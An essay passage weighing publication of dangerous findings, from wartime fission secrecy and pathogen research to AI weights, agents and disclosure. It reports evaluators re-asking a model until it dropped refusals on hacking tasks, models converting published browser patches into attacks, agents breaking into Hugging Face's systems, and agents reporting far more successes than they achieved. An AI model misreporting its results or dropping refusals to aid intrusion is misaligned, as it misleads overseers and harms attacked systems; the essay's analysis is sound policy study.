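Breit's committee kept measurements from the Germans, though they had some of the ideas anyway. Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker reasoned in July 1940 that a reactor would produce a new element suitable for a bomb, and Fritz Houtermans worked this out more fully in 1941. The Germans had no large reactor to make the element and no sample to test.

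### Did the silence mislead anyone?

The strongest argument for fission secrecy concerns a measurement of how readily graphite absorbs neutrons. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Graphite was cheap and plentiful, while the main alternative, heavy water, was very scarce. In the spring of 1940 the Columbia group found that sufficiently pure graphite absorbed few enough neutrons to be promising. Szilard wanted to keep the measurement secret. Fermi thought this absurd, but George Pegram, a physicist and dean at Columbia, sided with Szilard, and the measurement stayed secret until after the war.

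In January 1941 Walther Bothe measured German graphite in Heidelberg and got a result that seemed to rule it out for use in a reactor, most likely because the graphite was impure. The German project came to depend on heavy water from one plant in Norway. Norwegian saboteurs damaged the plant in February 1943, American bombers attacked it that November, and Germany never had a working reactor. Many accounts conclude that publishing the Columbia figure would have exposed Bothe's mistake. In 2000 the physicist Hans Bethe still gave the graphite error considerable weight.

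The historian Mark Walker disputes this in *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989), which draws on the project's reports. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, showed in 1941 that impurities could explain Bothe's result. According to Walker, army scientists understood this but judged that graphite that was pure enough would cost too much when heavy water seemed to be available. If Walker is right, the Columbia figure would have confirmed what they already suspected.

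Walker's version fits the documents better. The secret still had some value in his version, because with a reliable figure the army would have known that purification was worth paying for, though nobody knows whether the army would have funded it. But in 1942 the army also concluded that nobody could build a bomb in time to affect the war, and the project stayed small. A correct figure for graphite would have done little to bring it near the scale of the American project, which cost about two billion dollars and employed more than a hundred thousand people at its peak.

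Withholding papers also drew attention to the research. Early in 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the air force, looked through American journals for responses to a discovery he had made about fission. He found none and noticed that the leading American nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on the subject. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin in April. It is unclear how much his letter mattered, since Soviet spies had obtained a British report on the bomb in 1941. Spies also gave the Soviets far more than any journal could have. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely copied an American design that the physicist Klaus Fuchs had passed to Moscow.

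Flyorov could interpret the gap only because he knew the field well enough to expect papers on fission. Breit's committee might have hidden the gap better by letting harmless papers through, but that would have required more judgement about which ones were harmless.

### The hydrogen bomb article

Physicists withheld the fission papers voluntarily, but in 1979 the US government went to court to stop *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, from publishing an article that explained the basic principle of the hydrogen bomb. The journalist Howard Morland had written it from public sources and interviews to show that secrecy about nuclear weapons mainly kept citizens out of the debate. The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about weapon design as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, even if that person never saw a classified document.

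In March a federal judge, Robert Warren, issued an injunction against publication. He thought the article might help a medium-sized country build such a weapon sooner, though he didn't consider it a do-it-yourself guide. He in effect put the burden of proof on the publisher, reasoning that wrongly stopping the article would damage the freedom of the press, but wrongly allowing it might result in nuclear war.

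The injunction lasted six months, and by suing, the government signaled to foreign weapons laboratories that Morland's article was worth reading. In September a Madison newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer with an interest in nuclear weapons, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped its case the next day, and the article appeared in the November issue.

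There's no evidence that the article helped anyone build a hydrogen bomb. Five countries had tested one by 1968, each after a large programme of its own, and a country needs a working fission bomb before it can attempt a hydrogen bomb. Warren's comparison was reasonable but incomplete, because it left out how little the article changed the probability of the disaster he feared.

### Asilomar was a pause in experiments

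In biology's best-known act of restraint, scientists limited their laboratory work but withheld no findings. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, traces it to an experiment that Paul Berg planned at Stanford in 1971. Berg wanted to join bacterial genes to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus, and his student Janet Mertz was curious whether the virus's DNA would reproduce in bacteria. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters, and the bacterium they planned to use lives in the human gut. When Mertz described the plan at a summer workshop on Long Island, the microbiologist Robert Pollack, who was there, telephoned Berg to object. There was reason to worry about SV40, because it had contaminated some batches of polio vaccine, and a survey in 1961 and 1962 found antibodies to it in many of the people vaccinated.

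Berg put the experiment off. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain kinds of recombinant DNA work. The following February, about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the estimated risk.

The technique was already in print, and the letter drew more attention to it. Pollack objected partly to secrecy. Fredrickson reports him saying that nobody should be allowed to do the first, messiest experiments in private and then announce them at a press conference. Asilomar is therefore a precedent for limiting dangerous actions, which Davis accepted in principle, but it gives little guidance on whether to publish findings that give people a dangerous power.

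Davis thought the biologists had gone public too soon and would have preferred a small committee. In a 1983 book review, he complained that the meeting had turned guesses into a finely graded scale of risk. Fredrickson, who directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) during most of the dispute that followed, called the agreement commendable but described half a decade of recriminations in town meetings, courts and Congress. He thought the scientists had put their own freedom at risk by restricting themselves.

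That drawback was real, but the pause was short and led to a workable way of learning about the hazard. Philippe Kourilsky, a French biologist whom Fredrickson quotes, recalled that nobody could find out how dangerous the experiments were without doing some of them. A long pause would have left the danger unknown. NIH let work resume under strict containment, and could then relax its rules as reassuring evidence came in. Its guidelines have lasted about fifty years. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all biological hazards while cutting paperwork for low-risk research.

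### Mousepox and the 1918 influenza virus

The first modern dispute over publishing a dangerous finding in biology began with an accidental discovery. Researchers in Canberra, led by Ronald Jackson and Ian Ramshaw, wanted to control plagues of mice with a virus that would make them infertile. They altered mousepox, a relative of smallpox, and found that their version killed mice that normally resist the disease, including some that had been vaccinated. The result raised fears that someone might do the same to smallpox. After some debate about whether they should publish, the researchers did so in full in 2001.

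Nobody is known to have misused the paper. Other scientists used the finding to test treatments, and an American group reported in 2003 that it could protect mice against an even deadlier version of the virus. The lack of known misuse is weak evidence that publication was safe, because very few people have ever tried to make a biological weapon. Still, the case supports Davis's premise about foresight, because a committee reviewing a proposal for mouse contraception would have had little reason to expect a more lethal virus.

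In 2005 Terrence Tumpey and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention rebuilt the virus behind the 1918 influenza pandemic, which killed around fifty million people. The virus had long since disappeared in its original form, so they worked from a genetic sequence that Jeffery Taubenberger's group had recovered from preserved tissue. Before the papers appeared, the government asked its new advisory board on dual-use biology, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, for an urgent opinion. The board unanimously supported full publication. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the computer scientist Bill Joy objected in the *New York Times* that the sequence was a recipe for a weapon.

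Publishing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus was probably the right decision, largely because people already had some protection. Descendants of the virus had circulated for much of the century, so many people had some immunity to related strains, and antiviral drugs worked against viruses carrying its genes. Scientists later found that a vaccine for the 2009 pandemic strain protected mice against the 1918 virus too. The research also helped explain why the original virus had been so deadly. But publication is permanent, so anyone who later becomes able to build the virus will already have the sequence.

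### Two bird flu papers

The advisory board reached the opposite conclusion in 2011, then changed its mind. H5N1 is a bird flu virus that had by then killed about 60 per cent of the nearly 600 people with confirmed infections, although milder cases had probably gone uncounted. It rarely passed from one person to another. Two NIH-funded teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin and Tokyo, produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, the animals usually used in place of people in influenza research. The teams wanted to know whether H5N1 could ever cause a pandemic and which changes would give warning of one.

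In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. Fouchier had already described his result at a conference in Malta. Anyone following the field knew that an H5N1 virus could become transmissible between mammals, so the board could at most withhold the method.

The board's compromise was hard to carry out because health officials and influenza researchers in many countries had good reason to want the details, and nobody had a system for sending these only to them. Under a 1985 presidential directive, the American government was supposed to control federally funded basic research only by classifying it. Proposals for tiered access to biological design data now try to fill this gap. In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization, attended mostly by influenza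 specialists and officials, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

The board met again at the end of March to consider revised manuscripts. It now voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Members had learned that the ferrets infected through the air with Fouchier's virus had survived, although many people had assumed they died. They had also heard more about how the mutations might help scientists monitor wild viruses. One of the six dissenters, Michael Osterholm, complained that the board had heard mainly from people with an interest in publication. The Dutch government made Fouchier obtain an export licence before he sent his manuscript to *Science*. Kawaoka's paper appeared in May 2012 and Fouchier's in June, so the dispute delayed them by about half a year.

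Influenza researchers also voluntarily stopped this kind of experiment in January 2012. They had promised a sixty-day pause, but it lasted a year, while governments wrote new rules for laboratories. No known attack or outbreak has come from the papers. The papers have helped surveillance laboratories, which look for the published mutations. But the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and others have argued that finding one of these mutations in a wild virus is an unreliable warning, because the same mutation can have different effects in different strains.

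The 12-to-6 vote bears on Davis's premise. The members were experts who had the finished manuscripts and knew exactly which misuse they feared, yet they disagreed about whether the harm or the benefit would be greater.

### Horsepox and the return of an extinct virus

In 2018 David Evans and colleagues at the University of Alberta published their reconstruction of horsepox, a virus that may no longer exist in nature. They built it with DNA ordered from a commercial supplier, and a small company paid for the work in the hope of developing a safer smallpox vaccine. Horsepox isn't a threat to people, but it is closely related to smallpox, which killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century before vaccination eradicated it. The only known stocks of smallpox are in two guarded laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia.

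Evans told the World Health Organization about the work in 2016, and the press reported it in 2017. Two journals declined the paper. *PLOS ONE* then accepted it after the journal's committee on dual-use research judged that the benefits outweighed the risks. Critics such as the biosecurity scholar Gregory Koblentz replied that the expected gain was small because effective smallpox vaccines already existed, and they feared that the paper made it easier to recreate smallpox.

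Evans argued that the result was no surprise, because scientists had built the much smaller poliovirus from its sequence in 2002. Experts had already expected that someone could make a poxvirus. But a demonstration by a small team removes any doubt, and a published account helps the next team avoid some of the failures. The critics had the better case, because the modest benefit for vaccines could be achieved in other ways. Rejecting the paper would have accomplished less than not funding or starting the project, because the news was already out when journals had to decide.

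### American rules in late 2026

The US government has increasingly tried to intervene at that earlier stage. After the H5N1 dispute, it introduced reviews for research on a short list of dangerous agents, and from 2014 to 2017 it stopped funding some experiments that might make influenza and two coronaviruses more dangerous. A policy issued in May 2024 combined and extended these reviews. COGR, an association of research universities, said the policy vastly increased the number of agents and types of experiment that needed review. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy took effect, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more harmful, and called for a replacement policy within 120 days.

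The replacement took more than fourteen months. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, prohibits federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if serious harm to society could result. These include making an agent more harmful or more transmissible, weakening the protection vaccines give, changing which hosts the agent infects, and rebuilding an eradicated or extinct agent. The ban would very probably cover the H5N1 experiments and the reconstruction of the 1918 virus. It would not have covered the horsepox work, because that was privately funded and took place in Canada.

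Research that might produce one of these outcomes can still get funding, but only if a single independent review body finds that it doesn't meet the definition of prohibited research. Scientists must assess their own projects in writing, and their institutions must check them. If work unexpectedly meets that definition, the scientist must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. An institution that breaks the rules may lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The duty to stop matters for accidents like the mousepox result, which a review of proposals probably wouldn't catch.

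The policy restricts publication much less. It suggests that journals consider a stricter review for risky manuscripts, and it requires authors to describe their precautions if a journal asks. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary by ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, adds that the government does not intend to impede the publication of basic or applied research. Purely computational work is exempt unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concerns. A scientist may therefore use federal money to design a more dangerous virus on a computer, but not to build it. The White House is to convene a group to monitor the overlap between biology and AI.

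Davis would have recognised part of this as regulation of dangerous actions, since making a more transmissible virus is itself hazardous. But the U.S. Government can also ban research that poses an information hazard, so it is restricting the search for some dangerous powers. It asks reviewers to judge whether experts would expect an outcome to have more than a trivial chance of happening. Davis distrusted such forecasts, but they are easier to make when an experiment is designed to produce a known property.

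Scientists disagree about whether the new U.S. rules restrict the right pathogen research. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the rules' broadly defined categories would hamper the response to future outbreaks, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service at the University of Minnesota. The society's strategy chief wanted the government to fund safer facilities and training instead. Even some scientists who favour tighter regulation fear that the vague wording will make the rules less clear, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

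As of late 2026, the new system is only partly in place. NIH's July notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), keeps every project already flagged as potentially dangerous on hold until the agency sets its own requirements. The government was due to set up the review body by 18 October and issue guidance to institutions by 17 November. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a page that tracks new regulations, still listed the policy among future changes and advised institutions to watch for agency guidance. The ban still does not cover privately funded research, but the government encourages institutions to review it in the same way and has a working group considering further rules.

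### Materials, rediscovery and defences

The scarcity of bomb material explains much of the difference between physics and biology. In the 1960s, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a fission bomb from public information, and they produced a credible design in under three years. But they could not have built the bomb without enriched uranium or plutonium, which require an industry to make. That is why Morland's article did so little harm. The papers that Breit's committee held back were more sensitive because their likely readers were governments that could build such an industry.

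A virus, by contrast, reproduces itself, so the main barriers are getting a first sample and having the skill to work with it, much of which people learn in the lab rather than from papers. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, and it tried to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s without any confirmed deaths. It then turned to nerve gas and killed thirteen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. This suggests that published biology was much harder to use than it looked, at least thirty years ago. The horsepox paper is worrying because it showed that guarding samples is no longer enough to control a virus.

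Findings can be withheld for longer when fewer people could make the same discovery. Several laboratories were able to count fission neutrons in 1939, so a single refusal in Paris ended Szilard's plan. Few places outside the United States had the equipment to make plutonium, so a committee covering American journals could keep those results back for five years. Two teams produced transmissible H5N1 at about the same time, which suggests that others could have followed even if both papers had left out the method. The horsepox team had fewer obvious rivals because hardly anyone else with the skill had a reason to spend the money.

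Publishing a dangerous finding can do more good when a defence is possible. Nobody could have used the plutonium papers to protect a city from an atomic bomb, so publishing them in 1941 would have helped Germany and made the public almost no safer. Influenza researchers could use the 1918 sequence to work on vaccines and drugs, and they far outnumbered the likely attackers. Smallpox is a harder case. Governments hold large stocks of vaccine, but most people alive today have never had it because routine vaccination ended decades ago, so the defence would depend on how quickly health services could detect an outbreak and vaccinate the people around it.

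## How far is an AI finding from its use, and how long can it be kept back?

A reader of the plutonium papers would still have needed a reactor. Readers of AI research usually have less left to do, because they can rent computing power and download almost everything else they need. The amount of work left depends on the form in which researchers release a result.

### From an insight to a running service

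Suppose a team has built an AI system that finds exploitable flaws in software. The team could release anything from a general idea to a website that finds flaws for customers. The table lists the possible forms, roughly from least to most ready for use.

| What the team releases | Example | What a malicious reader still has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| General insight | Models get much better at finding flaws by practising on programs where a computer can check each success | The whole design, practice material, a strong base model and an expert team, with months of experiments that may fail |
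| Measurement | The system broke into six of ten test networks | The same as for an insight, but with much less doubt that the effort will pay off |
| Described method | A paper that sets out the training procedure | Programming, data and computing power: perhaps weeks of work for a skilled engineer |
| Code | The training program | Data, computing power, and enough skill to get the program running and repair it |
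| Dataset | Thousands of practice programs with known flaws | A training program (often a standard one) and computing power |
| Trained weights | The model itself | A computer that can run it, and the skill to install and direct it |
| Running service | A website where the customer names a target | An account, a payment, and a request that the provider doesn't block |

Turning a method into trained weights can be extremely expensive. The Chinese company DeepSeek put the computing cost of turning a base model into its reasoning model R1 at about $294,000, on top of roughly $6 million for the base model. Once the weights exist, using them costs very little. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), prices one long simulated attack on a company network at about $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the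 Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. So when a capability takes large-scale training, a paper mainly saves readers guesswork, and they still face most of the expense unless they also have the weights.

Some findings skip most of the range. A jailbreak that fits into one sentence is ready to use as soon as someone describes it.

An AI finding is easiest to use as a running service, but publishing a model's weights is riskier because the developer gives up the control over users that a service provider keeps.

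### Why weights don't fit Davis's division

Davis assumed that a discovery reaches the public as an idea and that somebody then has to build something with it, which gives society time to foresee the application. A model's weights are already built when they are released, and because they are a file of numbers, people can copy them as easily as a paper. Yet having the weights gives people little understanding of the model, since someone can run it for years without learning why it works.

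If weights count as knowledge, Davis's policy would leave them unrestricted and limit each harmful use. If they count as an application, it would have society decide whether to allow them before their release. A US export rule issued in January 2025 combined the two approaches. It would have required licences to send the weights of the most powerful closed models to many countries, but it exempted published weights. The government withdrew the rule that May, before companies had to comply.

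For model weights, Davis's reasons are a better guide than his labels of "knowledge" and "application". He wanted knowledge to be free mainly because nobody can foresee its uses, and this is partly true of weights. AISI points out that people can run open-weight models privately, adapt them to special tasks and do safety research that needs direct access to the weights. Many of these people will have purposes that the developer never considered. But a developer can test a model before releasing it, whereas nobody could test a discovery in bacterial genetics before it was made. Such tests can miss abilities that users later draw out, so they are better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe.

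Davis also relied on society's ability to control applications, and weights fit this part of his argument worst. Gene therapists need clinics, but a regulator can't see someone running a model on a private computer. Training the model to refuse harmful requests is a weak substitute for that control. When V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers asked again until it complied. By Davis's reasoning, weights with a seriously dangerous capability should therefore be classed with applications, even though they are information. The weights of most models carry no such capability, and his case for openness applies to them well enough.

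### Who gains from a publication

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked whether publishing research that people could misuse leads to more misuse or less. They wrote after OpenAI delayed releasing its text generator GPT-2, when people on both sides of the dispute were borrowing arguments from computer security.

How much a publication helps attackers depends partly on counterfactual possession, the chance that they would have the knowledge anyway, either by discovering it themselves or by getting it from other attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe set aside the argument that another researcher will soon publish the same thing, because they think researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This reasoning is sound if rivals would follow a common rule, but it is less convincing once a rival has refused, as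 Joliot-Curie's group did in 1939, because one team then keeps very little secret by not publishing.

The other factor is absorption capacity, a reader's ability to understand a publication and use it. It depends on whether attackers follow the research, how much they need beyond the publication, and whether they can turn defensive knowledge into an attack, for instance by studying a detector to learn how to evade it.

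Both factors apply to defenders too. A publication does little for people who already knew about the danger or who can't use the information. Even if it reaches the right people, it improves security only if three further things go well:

- More people or organisations start working on a solution.
- An effective solution exists. A small change may remove the weakness, or defenders may be able to detect attacks and stop them, but some weaknesses are fundamental to a system and some attacks would overwhelm any defence.
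- People can adopt the solution at a tolerable cost. The owner of a website can repair it centrally, whereas a researcher who showed in 2003 how to copy the master key of a building left thousands of owners with locks to replace.

Software flaws are good candidates for publication by these standards. The maker can often write a patch (a small repair to the program) within weeks and send it to users over the internet, and attackers have a fair chance of finding the flaw on their own. A design for a uranium centrifuge is at the other extreme, because publishing it doesn't help anyone defend against nuclear weapons.

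A simple formula shows which attackers gain most. Let $a$ be the probability that an attacker can apply a finding once it is in print, and $d$ the probability that the attacker would have had it anyway. Publication raises the attacker's chance of using it by roughly

$$a(1-d).$$

In an invented example, a novice with $a = 0.05$ and $d = 0$ gains 0.05. A competent criminal group with $a = 0.8$ and $d = 0.1$ gains 0.72. A state with its own researchers might have $a = 1$ and $d = 0.9$ and gain only 0.1. The criminal group gains most from publication because it can apply the finding but would probably not have discovered it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone".

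The zone depends on what researchers release. A deep insight helps highly capable people who could almost have reached it themselves. Code matters more to weaker readers, because strong ones can write their own from the paper, and weights matter most to people who can't afford the training. The zone includes nearly everyone below the world's best scientists when only a handful of them could have made the discovery, and it extends down to people with almost no skill when a ready-made program does all the work.

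### Their conclusion, and how it has aged

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research makes security worse in a significant fraction of the cases where misuse is a concern, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Their main reason was that AI imitates people, so its misuse often exploits social habits that software updates can't change. For example, criminals had recently used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive on the telephone, exploiting people's habit of recognising each other by voice. Automatic detection is only a partial answer, because it could mean monitoring private calls and because attackers can train their systems to evade it. Publication may also teach defenders little, since many of them are large technology companies that could have made the discovery themselves.

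They called the analysis preliminary and applied it only to deliberate misuse. It leaves out accidents, wider effects such as military instability, and every benefit of publishing apart from security. It therefore estimates how publication changes the harm in the inequality behind Davis's argument, but not the rest of the gain, so a finding that fails the test might still be worth publishing. They also expected results to differ across AI research, and advised judging a whole strand of work instead of one paper, because later researchers often remove the weakness that made an early result look harmless.

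The conclusion still fits fake voices well. It fits research on AI systems that attack ordinary software less well, because defenders can patch that software. However, patching has become less safe. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the research group's findings, reports that GLM-5.3 turned repairs to the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published these repairs but not yet sent them to users. Attackers have always been able to use a repair to find the flaw it fixes, but few could do it cheaply before users had the update. So AI research may now seem less unusual compared with software flaws, partly because software flaws have become more dangerous to disclose.

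### Agents that turn papers into working systems

When Shevlane and Dafoe wrote, attackers needed their own skill or hired help to put a paper to use. AI agents, which can write and run programs and work through long tasks, now do part of that work. Researchers have mostly measured how well agents do this on harmless papers.

The most detailed recent figures come from Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *RECLAIM*. They chose one central result from each of 100 papers presented at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. They gave four AI agents each paper, any materials released with it, and a budget of computing time. To succeed, an agent had to reproduce the published number, within a tolerance, by running an experiment itself. Another AI model checked the logs, and its verdicts mostly agreed with those of human graders.

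The best agent reproduced 41 per cent of the papers that came with code, data and weights, 27 per cent of those without weights, and 15 per cent of those without code. Each attempt cost $12.21 on average, or $66 per success when failures are counted. Recent models have effectively solved CORE-Bench, an easier test in which agents only have to rerun released code that already works.

Leaving out the code therefore still seems to make a paper harder to reproduce. The strongest agent overall, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reproduced 14 of 34 papers with everything released but only 4 of 33 without code, and most successful runs used the authors' own program. However, the two groups contained different papers, and the ones without code may have been harder. Missing weights mattered less, partly because the experiments were small enough for an agent to train the model again. An agent could not do that with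 a model that cost millions of dollars to train.

These figures probably understate what a determined reader could do. Salunkhe and colleagues left out the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google because of their cost, and each agent had only one try at each paper. An attacker also does not need to match a published number, since a slightly worse version of an attack may still work. In 76 of the 400 attempts, the agent ran a faithful version of the experiment but missed the target.

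Other evidence suggests that agents are getting better at reproducing research and that this skill can spread. On PaperBench, which tests whether agents can rebuild papers from scratch, the best agent scored 21 per cent in the original 2025 test. LLM Stats' *PaperBench* lists the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 at 63.5 per cent, although the test conditions may have differed. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, trained a fairly small open-weight model to reproduce figures from papers, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 doing the programming. Each attempt had one hour on a seventh of a high-end chip. Their agent, Faraday, did better than both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, each working alone, on 60 per cent of tasks from fields outside its training, though its average lead was only 6 to 8 per cent. Faraday depended on GPT-5.5, which OpenAI runs as a service,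 so OpenAI could still have cut off anyone who misused the agent.

People working with agents can also check many papers quickly. In a 19-day event, 1,221 participants used coding agents to check 2,226 papers from ICML, another large conference. According to a summary of Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, the automated judges found at least one verified claim in 51 per cent of the papers and a full reproduction in 266, about 12 per cent. Separate teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers.

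As that disagreement indicates, agents are still bad at judging whether they have succeeded. In the study by Salunkhe and colleagues, agents reported 128 successes, but the checks confirmed only 73. One agent, MiniMax-M2.7, reported 43 when it had achieved 10. Such errors hardly matter to someone attacking a computer, who can see whether the attack worked, but they matter a great deal to a novice following instructions for growing a virus, who may not be able to tell a wrong protocol from a right one.

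Experts can supply that judgement, so for now they probably gain more than novices. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August 2026 the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day to run agents, and researchers at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. But people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours, according to The Rundown AI.

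Agents raise $a$ in the formula above, and eventually they should raise it most for people who started with little. They also raise $d$, because an agent that can implement a method can also try variations and find methods of its own. The Decoder reported, for example, that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol trained a smaller model from a loosely specified instruction. Suppose agents raise the novice's $a$ to 0.4, and the criminal group's $a$ to 0.9 and $d$ to 0.5. The novice's gain from a publication then rises from 0.05 to 0.4, while the group's falls from 0.72 to 0.45. There are far more novices than competent criminal groups, so the main reason to withhold a method may shift from stopping skilled attackers to stopping unskilled ones.

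### From o1 to R1

Davis held that nobody can suppress a discovery permanently. The best-documented test of this claim in AI is the reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers.

OpenAI released an early version of o1, the first well-known reasoning model, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) disclosed the general idea, which was to teach the model to reason in steps through large-scale reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards for success), but OpenAI did not publish the method in detail. It also hid the model's full reasoning from users, partly for competitive advantage. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took this to mean that OpenAI didn't want other companies to train their models on that reasoning.

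DeepSeek offered a preview of a similar model ten weeks later. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after o1's first release, it published R1's weights and a paper on how it had trained the model. R1 beat o1 on 5 of 11 benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Within days, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, reproduced the basic effect in a very small model, on a number puzzle, for about $30.

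It is unclear how independent DeepSeek's work was. Fortune (2025) reported that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, saw "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had used distillation, training a model on the outputs of another company's model. Sacks gave no details. DeepSeek later denied deliberately training R1 on OpenAI's outputs, but acknowledged that its base model had learned from web pages that might contain some. If Sacks was right, DeepSeek got part of the knowledge from a running service, and withholding the paper could not have prevented that.

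The four months are also counted from the announcement, and the discovery came earlier. In November 2023 the press described an OpenAI project called Q\*, which later reports identified as a forerunner of o1. OpenAI had therefore kept its approach private for at least ten months before showing that it worked, and no rival released an equivalent in that time. The announcement probably helped rivals catch up sooner by confirming what was worth trying, although they were also gaining computing power and might have got there soon anyway.

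### The lag behind closed models

Several groups now measure how long open-weight models take to match closed ones. Epoch AI combined scores from many tests and found that between January and late May 2026 the best open-weight model was on average four months behind. Epoch AI counted an open-weight model as caught up when it was no longer significantly worse than the closed one. If the open-weight model has to score higher, the lag is six months.

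AISI found in mid-2026 that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind in skill at attacking computers, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models through most of 2025. In the latest estimate, published on 16 October 2026, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. The two groups used different tests, so their figures don't show that the gap has widened since the summer.

Open models may be somewhat further behind closed ones than public tests suggest. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers of open-weight models may be tuning them to the public tests. Companies with closed models also don't always release their best ones, so a comparison of released models misses part of their lead.

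The cost of a given level of skill is also falling. On the hacking tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from November 2025, cost AISI $12.50 per task. V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the best models from a year or less before. Discovery is getting cheaper too. In July 2026 one researcher and an Anthropic model found a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures, for about $100,000.

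All of this supports Davis's claim, and suggests that an AI developer can now keep a capability to itself for months, whereas physicists once managed years. But R1 and GLM-5.3 became widely available because a few companies with many chips and skilled engineers reached the capability and then chose to publish the weights. Most attackers could not have trained such models and would otherwise have waited much longer. Davis's remark that other societies may decide differently explains these releases better than his remark about curiosity. Companies can also change their minds. Alibaba has published many open-weight models but offers some of its strongest, such as Qwen 3.6 Plus, only as a service.

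The lag is also a poor guide to how long a particular finding will stay secret. A rival may reach the same level of skill by a different method and never learn the one the first company withheld. But a simple jailbreak might occur to someone else within a week.

### When a delay of months is worth having

Suppose that withholding a finding keeps it from attackers for $D$ months, and that defenders need $F$ months to prepare. If the researchers publish at once, attackers have an opening of $F$ months. If the researchers instead tell the defenders privately and hold back the publication, the opening shrinks to $F - D$ months, or to nothing if $D$ is longer than $F$. The delay removes

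$$\min(F, D)$$

months of exposure. With a delay of six months, a company that can patch its software in one month closes the opening completely. A hospital network that needs two years is still exposed for eighteen months. If nobody tells the defenders, they start only when the finding comes out, and the delay postpones the opening without shortening it.

AISI describes the open-weight lag as time for defenders with access to the most capable closed models to prepare. The people who most need this time may be the least able to use it. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos, who opposes open release of dangerous capabilities, points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Six months is a small part of the time a hospital needs to prepare, though it would help one that had already begun.

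Withholding weights can also slow defenders, because some of them need the weights. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used the model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Such defenders can't begin some of their preparation until the weights are released. So a delay is more useful for a finding that defenders can act on in private, such as a flaw with a known repair, than for a model they would want to run themselves.

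Delaying publication can be worthwhile even when no defence is expected, if the danger is temporary. An attack on one AI model loses most of its value when the developer retires that model. Similarly, Breit's committee only had to keep the plutonium papers back until the war ended.

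## Should methods of attacking AI systems be published?

Long before chatbots existed, computer security researchers settled on a routine called coordinated disclosure for publishing attacks. Whoever finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately, gives the maker time to fix it, and then publishes. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University normally waits 45 days, and Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally waits 90. The deadline matters because some makers used to ignore private reports. Publication also gives users a reason to install the fix and helps other researchers find the same mistake elsewhere.

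AI researchers have adopted the practice of telling a developer about a flaw before publishing it. In July 2023 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found a way to make ChatGPT reveal text it had memorised in training, including people's contact details. They told OpenAI at the end of August and published 90 days later. They also warned that blocking one attack would leave the memorised text in the model, and that removing this underlying weakness would be much harder.

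### When warning the maker works

The routine works well if a repair exists, spreads quickly and ends the problem. AI systems meet these conditions to very different degrees.

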